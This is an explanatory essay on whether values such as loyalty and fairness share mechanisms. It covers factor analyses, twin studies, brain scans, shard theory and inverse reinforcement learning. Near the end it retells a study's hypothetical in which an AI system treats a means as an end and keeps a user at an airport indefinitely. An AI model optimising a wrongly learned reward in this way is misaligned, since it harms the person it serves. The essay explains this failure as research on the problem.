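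Atari and colleagues also looked for larger groupings among the six foundations. In American data, care and equality formed one group and the other four foundations formed another. But only 3 of the 19 samples (Ireland, New Zealand and Peru) showed two groups, while the other 16 showed one. In Peru, equality was grouped with purity. The division between individualizing and binding foundations therefore seems partly local. UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* similarly stresses that cultures differ in how the foundations relate to each other as well as in how much people endorse them.

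A single group in 16 samples might look like support for a single moral mechanism, but all 36 statements count agreement in the same direction. Anyone who tends to agree with whatever a questionnaire says will score high on everything. Suppose people's concerns for equality and proportionality are completely independent, each with a variance of 3, and that a tendency to agree adds the same amount to both scores, with a variance of 1. The correlation between the scores is then

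1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25,

slightly more than Atari and colleagues found on average. Zakharin and Bates hedged in the same way when they named their general factor "general/acquiescence".

### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz started from goals rather than judgements of right and wrong. In 1992 he described ten basic values, which he later tested in dozens of countries, and found that they form a circle. People who prioritise one value tend to prioritise its neighbours too, and to give low priority to the values on the opposite side. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in language models.

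| Part of the circle | Basic values | Opposite part |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |
| Conservation | tradition, conformity, security | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | Self-transcendence |

Hedonism, the tenth value, sits between openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz attributed the arrangement to practical conflicts between goals. For example, someone who spends the weekend getting ahead of her colleagues can't spend it helping them.

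In Schwartz's system, Anna's love for Tom and her loyalty to him would both count as benevolence, which covers caring for the people one is close to and being someone they can depend on. Her concern for the buyer would come under universalism, the neighboring value. Moral foundations theory puts loyalty among the binding foundations, which resemble Schwartz's conservation values. Loyalty is placed differently in the two systems largely because Schwartz's questions are about loyalty to friends, while the moral foundations questions are about loyalty to one's country.

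Part of the opposition between values in the circle comes from the way researchers calculate the scores. Some people rate every value as important, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating first. The ten adjusted scores then add up to zero, so nobody can be above their own average on all of them. If the ten values were independent and varied equally, this subtraction would make the correlation between any two of them −1/9, or about −0.11. But it would not put the same values opposite each other in country after country, so something else must also contribute to the circle.

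A single cause that raises every value together cannot explain Schwartz's circle of values, because it would not produce opposites. We also can't infer the number of mechanisms from the circle, because Schwartz treated the values as a continuum that can be divided more or less finely, like the colours on a colour wheel. He later divided it into nineteen values.

### Twins

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes on which people differ. Heritability is the proportion of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences. A simple estimate is

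heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

If identical twins correlate at 0.5 in their concern for loyalty and fraternal twins at 0.3, the estimate is 0.4, or 40%.

To look for a shared genetic factor, researchers correlate one twin's score for loyalty with the other twin's score for fairness. A higher correlation in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs suggests that some of the same genetic differences affect both. *Genetic and Environmental Structure of Altruism Characterized by Recipients* compares two common ways to model this. The common-pathway model is the one that closely resembles a common mechanism, because in it genes and environment affect one underlying trait, which then affects every measured trait. In an independent-pathway model, shared genetic influences act on each measured trait directly, with a different weight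 for each.

Zakharin and Bates (2022) fitted common-pathway models to the moral foundations scores of 2,020 people in two twin studies. They needed three broad factors to fit the data, and estimated heritability at 49% for the individualizing factor, 66% for the binding factor and 40% for a general moral factor. The paper is less clear about the separate foundations. They report specific genetic influences on care, fairness and purity in the abstract, but say in the discussion that three of the five specific effects were not significant, which would leave only two. They suggest that the differences between foundations such as loyalty and authority may be purely learned, but think it equally plausible that their short questionnaires could not detect the genetic effects.

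Kevin Smith and colleagues had earlier found little evidence that the foundations are heritable, and found that people's scores changed substantially over time. Haidt responded on The Righteous Mind (2016), the website for his book of the same name, by publishing his review of an earlier draft. He argued that the first round of the twin study had measured the foundations too poorly to support any conclusion. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* used moral dilemmas instead of the foundations questionnaire and did find genetic influence, so the heritability results depend on the measure used and are a shaky basis for counting mechanisms.

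Other twin studies have found divisions within apparently single concerns. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes a study by Bates of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins. It measured two parts of utilitarian thinking, the view that we should do whatever brings about the most good. Heritability was 58% for impartial concern for everyone's welfare and 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good, but the two were largely genetically independent. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* likewise separates a principled concern for justice from an opportunistic one. For example, a man may be outraged when a colleague cheats him but not mind at all when he gains by cheating others.

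Schwartz's values partly overlap genetically with the moral foundations. *Basic value orientations and moral foundations* (2021) analysed ratings from 924 people and a twin sample of 555 pairs. Conservation values and binding foundations shared many genetic influences but also had separate ones. Self-transcendence and the individualizing foundations were genetically linked despite differing in structure. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values because researchers had paid little attention to where differences in values come from.

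The percentages may be too high. The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* compares twin estimates with those from studies that look for genetic variants directly. For height, the direct studies give about 45% and twin studies 70–80%. For behavioural problems, the direct studies give 6% and twin studies 58%. Twin studies also assume that parents treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

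Two values can be genetically correlated even if no gene affects both. Suppose that entirely different genes influence concern for loyalty and concern for purity, but people who care about loyalty tend to marry people who care about purity. Their children will tend to inherit both sets of genes, and after a few generations the two values will be genetically correlated.

### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. In *Is Morality Unified?* (2011), Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues used it to scan people as they judged stories about physical harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust. Dishonest acts mainly engaged regions that people use to think about other minds, disgusting acts mainly engaged regions involved in emotion, and harmful acts mainly engaged regions involved in understanding actions. These differences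 were much larger than the differences between acts that people judged wrong and acts they judged acceptable within each type of story.

Hopp, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues tested moral foundations theory in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation* (2023). They scanned the brains of 64 people rating short descriptions of moral wrongs, such as cheating on a test, and of merely odd behaviour, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. All kinds of moral wrong produced more activity than odd behaviour in a brain network that people also use to work out what others think and intend. But a computer program could identify which foundation a judgement involved from the finer pattern of activity.

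Frederic Hopp, the first author, concluded that the views of morality as one thing and as many are "not necessarily mutually exclusive". In UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, he compares the result to how the brain responds to pictures of houses and faces. Both activate the same region, and the pattern of activity within it shows which one a person is looking at.

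Hopp's comparison also shows the weakness of the evidence. Stories about sexual disgust mention bodies and stories about disloyalty mention groups, so a program might recognise the subject of a story without detecting a different way of judging it. The shared activity is equally ambiguous, because people have to think about what someone meant to do both when judging any of these acts and when following a card game.

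Purity looks divided in the brain as well. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) checked which moral violations produced similar patterns of brain activity. Physical and psychological harms produced similar patterns in the precuneus. Purity violations involving disease and those involving sex produced similar patterns in the left inferior frontal gyrus, but each kind also had its own distinct set of regions. Behavioural data divided purity in the same way. Purity may therefore be a poor test case for the number of moral systems, because people who argue about it could be arguing about two different things.

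Researchers who start from other categories find other divisions. Chen et al. (2025) showed people a full-length film, without asking them to judge anything, and identified four dimensions: virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. These also had distinct patterns of brain activity, which overlapped somewhat, particularly near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. If care and loyalty count as separate systems because their patterns differ, virtue and rebellion should too, and there is no obvious limit to how many systems could be counted this way.

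Greene and Young (2020) drew a different conclusion from two decades of such studies. They wrote that the moral brain is more or less the whole brain, doing its ordinary work on problems we happen to call moral, and not the dedicated "moral organ" some researchers had once hoped to find. *Are moral judgments unified?* (2014) considered and rejected six candidates for something all moral judgements have in common, including brain mechanisms, content, form and function. If these writers are right, love, loyalty and fairness could share general abilities, such as reading intentions and comparing the downsides of different choices, but differ in what they make people care about.

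### What differences between people can't show

Factor analyses and twin studies analyze differences between people, so they cannot detect a value that everyone holds equally. Genes cause people to grow legs, but the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions result from accidents. Likewise, if all parents loved their children equally, parental love would correlate with nothing and have a heritability of zero, no matter how strongly evolution had shaped it.

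For the same reason, two values can share a mechanism without being correlated. If a thousand houses have the same voltage and people choose their bulbs at random, the brightness of the kitchen lamp will be unrelated to the brightness of the bedroom lamp, even though one power supply runs both lamps in each house.

Correlations can also arise without a single source. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out in 1916, when Charles Spearman was arguing that the correlations between mental tests revealed one general ability. Suppose there are 100 equal and independent causes, such as genes, habits and experiences, and that each trait draws at random on half of them. Any two traits will have about 25 causes in common, and their correlation will be

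(causes they share) / (causes affecting each) = 25/50 = 0.5.

If the five moral foundations were five such traits, each pair would correlate at about 0.5, and a standard analysis would find one general component that accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 60% of the variation. But only about 3 of the 100 causes (100/2⁵) would affect all five traits. A general moral factor, genetic or otherwise, could be a summary of this kind of overlap.

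A pattern across people may even be the opposite of the pattern within each person. Skilled typists are faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Similarly, people who value fairness more than average might also value loyalty more than average, even though Anna, deciding what to tell the buyer, can act on one only by going against the other.

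To learn whether the two concerns share a mechanism in Anna, a researcher would have to change one and see what happened to the other. The whistleblowing experiment in which people wrote in praise of fairness or loyalty came close, but it measured only how willing they were to report a wrong. A person becomes more willing to report if she cares more about fairness, less about loyalty, or both.

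## How inborn drives become values during a lifetime

A girl's parents hug her when she shares her sweets and when she sticks up for her brother. If common learning is the right account of her values, her fairness and loyalty both come from that one reward. To judge whether people acquire values this way, we need to know what they are born with and what experience adds.

### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that people are born with fairly crude reward circuits, and that most of the rest of the brain starts out more or less random and learns from experience. A reward strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, a process AI researchers call credit assignment. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so it strengthens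 the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily the next time the friend is nearby. Pope and Turner call a learned influence of this kind a "shard".

Their example is a baby who likes juice. He gets some in his mouth by luck and learns to grab a pouch in front of him. Later he learns to move towards a pouch across the room, and eventually to work out where one might be when he can't see it. Each success strengthens the thoughts that came just before it, so grabbing gradually develops into something like planning.

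A shard is most active in situations like the ones in which it formed. Anna's friendship with Tom should affect her more when he is sitting in her kitchen than when she is on the phone to a worried buyer. Shard theory therefore predicts that what she decides will depend partly on who she is talking to. Several shards can be active at once and push her in different directions. Turner estimates that most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does.

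In this theory, reward shapes what people want but isn't itself what they want. Pope and Turner expect that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a family member. Rewards may have helped a man come to love his daughter, but he now wants her to be alive and well.

Turner later reported finding something like shards in a small neural network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. The network had separate circuits that he could manipulate one at a time, and the goal it pursued depended on the situation. So a system trained by reward can end up with several context-dependent goals, but this finding doesn't establish whether human brains do the same.

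### What genes can specify in advance

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner explains why he thinks so little of what people value is inborn. Even if selection favoured people who feared death, it would be hard for genes to build a circuit that detects the thought of death and triggers fear. Children have to learn what death is, and the neurons that come to store the idea probably differ from one child to another. Genes would have to guide the wiring to the right neurons before learning had settled which ones those were. Turner compares this to trying to make an AI system care about trees when its programmers can't know, before training, which parts of it will represent a tree.

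He concludes that genes cannot build a circuit that responds specifically when a person thinks about her family, suspects a swindle or considers cheating on her partner. The senses are an exception. The cells of the retina are in predictable places, so genes could, for example, build a detector for cute faces and connect it to reward.

An inborn circuit could find the concept of a person by its location if that concept ended up in roughly the same place in most brains. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout, so the circuit would look in the wrong place, yet blind people still care about others. As he admits, this rules out only one kind of detector. He first put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people below 4%. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he gave about 8% to the broader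 idea that genes can access several interesting mental events. He later lowered this to 3%, partly because of an old dispute about why chicks peck. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had considered pecking innate, but Zing-Yang Kuo traced it to movements chicks make inside the egg.

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that some valuations must be inborn because learning about value could never start without them. They begin with Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". A baby is something to care for, eat or live in, depending on whether the observer is its mother, a predator or a parasite. A mind that could only detect patterns in the world might learn any number of facts about the baby without ever learning that feeding it is good.

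Turner can accept all of this, since an inborn reward is an inborn valuation. The disagreement starts when Tooby and colleagues add that a valuation has to apply to something. To prefer being far from snakes, people need machinery that picks out snakes, registers how far away they are and gives each distance a value. Tooby and colleagues count this machinery as a sketchy inborn concept of a snake. They argue that jealousy similarly requires some inborn concept of a sexual rival.

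They also propose counting inborn motives by asking whether the standards a person uses for two kinds of thing could have developed from the same inborn core. A program that chose food for its kindness and friends for their flavour would do badly at both, so food and friendship must have separate standards. Walking doesn't need its own standard, because people walk to get other things they value. Their list of separate motives includes friendship, parenting, coalitions and certain kinds of moral transgression. But the flavour example only shows that the standards differ in adults. Pope and Turner could reply that a smile and a sweet taste are different rewards, and that people learn separate standards from them.

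Some evidence favours inborn concepts. Tooby and colleagues point out that children in American cities seldom come to fear cars, stoves or stairs, which do injure them, but often fear snakes, spiders and the dark. A commenter on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* described later research that explains such fears with fewer inborn concepts. On this view, the visual system gives extra attention to shapes that look like snakes or spiders, which makes it easier for children to learn to fear those animals.

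The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Tooby and colleagues don't claim that children are born with rich concepts. They expect evolution to have relied on "minimal sufficient specification", the least machinery that reliably picks out the right things. For example, one cue might be enough to tell men from women, and a fuller concept could then form around it. The smell by which a ewe recognizes her lamb is such a cue.

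Another commenter on Turner's essay thought evolution had repeatedly used this method, in which a crude inborn detector works well enough early in life to train a better one, which then takes over. The commenter's example was imprinting, such as when a gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees. A third commenter suggested that animals learn to care about signals from inside the body, such as hunger, because bodies regulated themselves long before brains could learn much.

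The remaining dispute is mostly about values whose objects have no distinctive look, sound or smell. Inborn cues for parental love are easy to think of, such as a hungry baby's cry. Cues for fairness are much harder to think of, since a man selling a car with a false mileage looks like any other car seller. Children might learn fairness from the disappointment of getting less than they expected, or from other people's angry faces, but these are guesses. If smiles and angry faces also teach them loyalty, then loyalty and fairness have more of their learning in common with each other than with parental love.

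### A friend's smile

A simple rule shows how a reward could build a value. Let V be the value that Anna's brain gives to seeing a new friend, and r the reward she gets from a meeting. After each meeting,

new V = V + 0.1 × (r − V).

The part in brackets is the difference between what she got and what she expected. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner made a rule of this form famous as an explanation of how animals learn, and neuroscientists have since found dopamine cells that appear to signal the same difference.

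Suppose V starts at 0 and the friend always smiles, which is worth 1. Each meeting closes a tenth of the gap between V and 1, so V is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n meetings, or about 0.65 after ten. If the friend then stops smiling, and Anna gets nothing else from the meetings, r drops to 0 and the same rule moves V back toward 0.

| Number of meetings | V while the friend smiles | V after the smiles stop |
|---|---|---|
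| 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

Under the same rule, if the girl's parents hug her ten times for sharing and ten times for standing by her brother, both values reach 0.65. A child who enjoys hugs half as much would reach only 0.33 on both. With common learning like this, children who respond strongly to affection would tend to be both fairer and more loyal, so fairness and loyalty would be correlated in questionnaire answers.

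But suppose the girl's classmates later take advantage of her, and she stops getting anything out of sharing. The value she gives to sharing falls, while her loyalty to her brother stays at 0.65. Common learning connects two values while a person is acquiring them, but afterwards they can change independently. So an experiment that changed an adult's fairness without changing her loyalty would count against a common mechanism, but not against common learning.

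### Values that outlast their rewards

People often go on caring about a friend who has stopped rewarding them. The rule can account for this when the friend emigrates, since V changes only when the two meet and so can stay at 0.65 indefinitely. The rule is harder to reconcile with continued care for a friend who has dementia and no longer smiles at his visitors or recognizes them. According to the table, hardly any of the value should be left by the twentieth visit. Some people do stop visiting, but others come every week for years.

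In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport used the term *functional autonomy* for such cases, in which a motive that once served another motive carries on without it. One of his examples was a man who first went to sea to earn a living and came to love it. He later became a rich banker and no longer needed a sailor's wages, but he still longed for the sea. Another was a mother who didn't want her baby and at first looked after it because she feared what the neighbours would say, but later did so out of love.

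Critics complained that the term "functional autonomy" names something without explaining it. It doesn't explain why the sailor who became a banker misses the sea but not the ship's biscuits. In 1961 Allport distinguished habits that keep going from interests that people make part of their idea of themselves. The banker may still see himself as a seafaring man, while the biscuits were probably never part of how he saw himself. This distinction helps, but it doesn't explain how a brain that learns from rewards could work this way.

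Dopamine cells fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive, which suggests that disappointment weakens a value. Boredom suggests the same. If rewards strengthened a value and their absence did nothing, the friendship would last forever, but so would every other enthusiasm.

Alternatively, the old learning may survive beneath the new. Ivan Pavlov found that when dogs stopped salivating at a signal because food no longer followed it, they would start again after a rest. Less may therefore have been lost than the table's 0.08 suggests. A visitor who feels nothing at the bedside might feel all her old affection return when she hears a song they used to dance to.

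A new reward may also replace the old one. Suppose visiting her friend gives Anna some self-respect, worth 0.3, because she thinks of herself as loyal. V then falls towards 0.3 instead of 0, and after ten visits without a smile it is 0.42. She would feel no self-respect unless she already thought that loyalty mattered, which is how Butler might have answered an egoist who said that she now visits for the sake of her self-respect.

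### Feelings and words

The V in the learning rule is a number, but people don't experience their values as numbers. Sotala proposes that human values are mental representations that carry the brain's estimates of value, partly by feeling good or bad. When Anna considers informing on Tom, the thought feels bad even though she hasn't calculated how much reward she would lose.

These representations group situations by what they lead to. Sotala's evidence includes a program from the company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari video games. In Space Invaders, the program came to represent two screens similarly if they were likely to lead to similar scores, even when the screens looked quite different. Anna could likewise feel that she had betrayed a friend whether she gave him away by speaking or let him down by keeping quiet. The program is only weak evidence about people, but it shows that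 learning from rewards can produce such groupings.

Feelings also spread from one thing to another. Sotala describes how someone who fears snakes may turn down invitations to the zoo, and then start to feel anxious whenever somebody might invite him. Good feelings could presumably spread in the same way, from a friend's smile to the friend himself, and then to his children.

An experiment with rats suggests that the learning rule is incomplete. Rats usually dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt, they start to want it before they have tasted it in that state. Under the rule, V could change only after they tasted it again. So at least some values depend directly on the body's current state as well as on past rewards. It is harder to think of a similar case for fairness, since Anna's concern about a stranger's mileage doesn't come from a bodily shortage.

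Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and an addict may want a drug he no longer likes. Sotala focuses on liking because he thinks it is closer to what matters to people, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. The woman who visits her friend with dementia is a difficult case for this view, because she may dread each visit, yet her loyalty seems as real a value as any. Sotala could answer that she likes the thought of standing by her friend, even if she dislikes the visits.

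Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI, thinks most human values are even more loosely connected to drives. In his account, the brain builds a model of the world mainly by learning to predict what comes next, and much of what people learn to predict is language. Fairness and loyalty are concepts in this model, and they get most of their meaning from the other concepts people associate with them. They come to affect behaviour through a combination of rewards, copying what other people do and approve of, and conscious planning. Drives are strong when someone is hungry or in danger, but they leave many choices open when basic needs are met, and learned concepts can settle those choices.

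Millidge observes that people sometimes change their values after a conversation or a book, and that they often act against the values they claim to hold. Both are hard to explain if values are only sums of past rewards. He calls his account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

Millidge's account fits some values better than others. Children hear adults argue about who deserves what long before they have much to divide, so language probably has some effect on their idea of fairness. But prairie voles bond with their partners without words, and babies cling to their mothers before they understand any. If Millidge is right, loyalty and fairness might be connected mainly by vocabulary. An English speaker can describe both informing on Tom and Tom's fraud as a betrayal of trust, and a child who learns the phrase in one setting may carry its bad feeling over to the other.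 In a language that used unrelated words for the two, the values might be less connected.

### The objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks accounts like shard theory understate the role of genes. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he calls shard theory a relatively "blank slate" theory. As he reads it, genes set up a few simple rewards before birth and then experience takes over, so genetic differences should matter less as people grow up.

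Miller cites a 2015 analysis that pooled twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. Heritability also tends to rise with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of kind and helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven.

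He also thinks Turner's argument proves too much. Genes don't need to locate a feature in the adult to build it, he argues, or nobody would have a spine or a heart. Pope replied that he and Turner accept that genes influence values. They were asking only how an inborn circuit could connect to a concept the brain has yet to learn, much as a chemist might ask which reactions could be going on in a cell. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that babies are born with a blink reflex but not with a desire for dollar bills. Selection may have affected both, but the desire must depend much more on experience.

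Pope added that shard theory doesn't predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, which is almost exactly the average Miller cites.

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher whose picture of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, explained why values might become more heritable with age even if people learn them. He supposes that people are born with different reward systems and gradually find the ways of living that suit them. In his example, Alice's reward system would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. As a sheltered child she never comes across any, so she can't hold them. By adulthood she has met many more people and read many more books, and has found them.

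The learning rule gives the same result. Suppose that, for genetic reasons, a smile is worth 1 to one child and 0.5 to another. After one meeting their learned values are 0.10 and 0.05, after ten they are 0.65 and 0.33, and in the long run they approach 1 and 0.5. The effect of the genetic difference grows with experience. Now suppose a smile is worth 1 to both children, but one has had five friendly meetings and the other fifteen. Their learned values are 0.41 and 0.79. After 45 more meetings each, both values are above 0.99, so the effect of the early difference in experience has almost disappeared. If most people's lives were like this, the heritability of friendliness would rise with age, even though friendliness was entirely learned.

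This shows that Miller's figures are compatible with both learning from inborn rewards and inborn concepts that mature late, so we can't use them to choose between the two explanations. Fuentes and Bird (2022) go further and deny that heritability measures how much nature contributes relative to nurture.

Byrnes disagrees with Pope and Turner that the inborn reward system is crude, which makes his view easier to reconcile with Miller's. He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of computer code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. There can't be separate genes for liking his neighbour Dani and liking the Charles River, but genes could affect his sense of beauty, and having had a first kiss by the river would explain the rest of his liking for it.

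Miller was not fully satisfied, and replied that evolutionary psychologists begin by asking what problem a behaviour evolved to solve, while people who label a behaviour "learned" tend to stop asking. He gave jealousy as an example. He also pointed out that genes can depend on the environment to supply whatever every child will meet, such as gravity or the regular patterns of social life. So a value can be an adaptation even though each person has to learn it, which seems right.

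Miller also claims that in most twin studies, growing up in the same family explains little of the difference between people, which is more of a problem for the example of the girl with the sweets. If children learned loyalty and fairness mainly from their parents' hugs, those raised together should be more alike than their genes would explain. The result suggests that differences in how warmly parents reward their children have little lasting effect. Parental rewards could still matter, because nearly all parents smile at a child who shares, and twin studies detect only the effects of differences.

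### Derived in origin, independent in operation

Experimenters can find out what a learned behaviour depends on by making the animal stop wanting the reward that taught it. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then fed the rats pellets away from the lever and made the rats ill afterwards, so that they no longer wanted the pellets. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed it less than before. But Adams found that rats with much longer training went on pressing whether or not they still wanted the sugar.

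Those rats had acquired only a habit, which repeats the same action, whereas someone who values a thing will find new ways to pursue it. Allport's banker, for example, might buy a boat or move to the coast, neither of which he did as a sailor. A value that began as a means to something else has become independent if the person keeps finding ways to pursue it after the original reward has gone.

Anna may have become loyal to Tom because he smiled at her and gave her lifts. Suppose he loses his licence and becomes bad-tempered. If she drifts away, she valued him for what he gave her, and her loyalty was derived in the ordinary sense. If she starts driving him to his appointments, her loyalty no longer depends on the lifts or the smiles, though it would never have begun without them. Many friendships are probably in between. For example, she might see him every week while he is good company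 and once a month when he isn't.

Values a person learned from the same reward can likewise become independent of each other. If hugs taught the girl both to share and to stand by her brother, she may still do both long after her parents have died. A quarrel over the inheritance could then end her loyalty to her brother without making her less fair to anyone else.

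## What a machine can infer about one value from another

If a quarrel over an inheritance can end a woman's loyalty to her brother without making her less fair, a machine may not be able to infer much about her loyalty from her fairness. How much it can infer depends partly on how it learned about her fairness, and the best-known method starts with people's behavior.

### Working backwards from behaviour

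In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine has a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) addresses the reverse problem, in which a machine observes what somebody does and looks for rewards that would make those actions the best ones available. The machine already knows the possible situations, called states, and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

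The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the test a candidate has to pass. Let R be a list of rewards, one for each state. The machine works out the total reward the person can expect from each state if she goes on as she does now, with later rewards counting for less. It then checks that no other action would take her somewhere better. If she always takes action 1, R passes when, for every other action a,

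(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P₁ and Pₐ list the probabilities of moving between states under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The discount γ is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state.

Usually many different lists pass. Suppose Anna could stay at home one Saturday, which we count as worth 0, but takes the bus to Tom's house. The bus ride comes one step after her decision and Tom's company comes two steps after it. If γ is 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 × (reward of the bus ride) + 0.81 × (reward of Tom's company).

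| Explanation | Bus ride | Tom's company | Worth of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys his company | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| She enjoys his company and dislikes buses | −1 | 3 | 1.53 |
| She enjoys buses | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| She cares about nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four explanations fit, because none of them makes staying at home the better choice. If nothing matters, no choice can be a mistake, so the last explanation fits any behaviour.

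Ng and Russell suggested choosing rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, while penalising large rewards so that most states get a reward of 0. This rules out the explanation that Anna cares about nothing, but the method can still pick a wrong explanation. If no reward can exceed 1 and the penalty is 0.85 per unit of reward, the machine will conclude that Anna loves buses. The ride comes sooner than Tom's company, so a unit of reward there adds slightly more to the gap between her action and the next best one.

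More evidence would correct this mistake. If Tom moved to the next street and Anna walked to see him, the machine could drop the theory about buses. Watching someone in enough different situations can remove most of the ambiguity, but only if she always does what is best by her own standards.

### When people may be irrational

People often fail to do what they themselves think is best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases and bad habits. A machine sees only the actions and has to infer both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the planner to suit it. This holds even if the machine knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so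 watching her for longer doesn't help.

Suppose Anna always protects Tom. She may care about him and plan sensibly. She may want nothing at all and protect him out of habit. Or she may want to ruin him but plan so badly that she always protects him instead.

A preference for simple explanations does little to rule out the last explanation, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. To turn the caring Anna into the malicious one, a programmer only has to reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner seek the lowest total instead of the highest, so the two programs are almost the same length.

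The explanation by habit may be shorter than the true one, because it only has to describe what Anna does. A realistic account also has to specify her biases and how strong they are. In one experiment, for example, thinking of an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for various goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer. They assume a reasonable programming language, since one could be designed in which the true explanation was a single character long.

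Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People evidently have some, because they often agree about what somebody else wants and when she is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people did not learn all of these assumptions by observation, much as Tooby and colleagues argued that learning about value could not start without inborn valuations. Even one assumption could help a lot. A machine that assumed people usually help their friends on purpose would immediately reject the explanation that Anna is malicious.

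### Mistaking a means for an end

A sensible person's choices also show what she wants as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an AI assistant whose user, Alice, chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant would do better to look for a healthier ice cream.

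Because of this confusion, a machine that rewards the means can reach the worst possible outcome instead of getting near the end. Marklund and colleagues give a small example, retold here as a story about holidays. Anna needs 100 days on average to save enough leave. She then spends one unpleasant day at the airport, worth −1, and one day with her sister abroad, worth 20. Over the whole cycle she averages (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 a day.

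Now suppose a machine assigns airports a reward of +1 because Anna goes to them so willingly. It calculates that the cycle earns (20 + 1)/102, or about 0.21 a day, while staying at the airport forever earns 1 a day. So it keeps her at the airport, where she actually gets −1 a day.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind has the same result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to repeat. They also show how a common way of training AI systems can cause this confusion. People compare two short pieces of behaviour, and the machine is trained as if they judged only what happened within each piece. If they also considered what would come next, the reward the machine learns includes the later benefits they hoped for. The proof that this causes harm covers only the small example, but the researchers expect similar trouble wherever the goal is rarely reached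 and an unpleasant step towards it can go on indefinitely.

### Passing value along

De Font-Reaulx thinks the same connection between means and ends can help a machine. He points out that inverse reinforcement learning would record Miriam's flu vaccination as something she finds rewarding, and so miss her reason for having it. A machine that inferred the reason could predict her attitude to many other things, such as sitting next to a colleague with a cough. His answer to the value generalization problem is that the machine should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour.

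His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

The first term, r(o), is the intrinsic value of o. Each Impact term is the difference that o makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some further outcome x. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Then

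Impact = (−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.20) = −5 + 20 = +15.

If the injection has no intrinsic value for her, vaccination is worth +15. If the injection hurts and she values the pain at −2, vaccination is worth +13. If she is already immune, the Impact is 0 and she has no reason to get vaccinated. Here the formula differs from the usual "value" of a state in reinforcement learning, which would be equally high for an immune person whether or not she had the vaccine.

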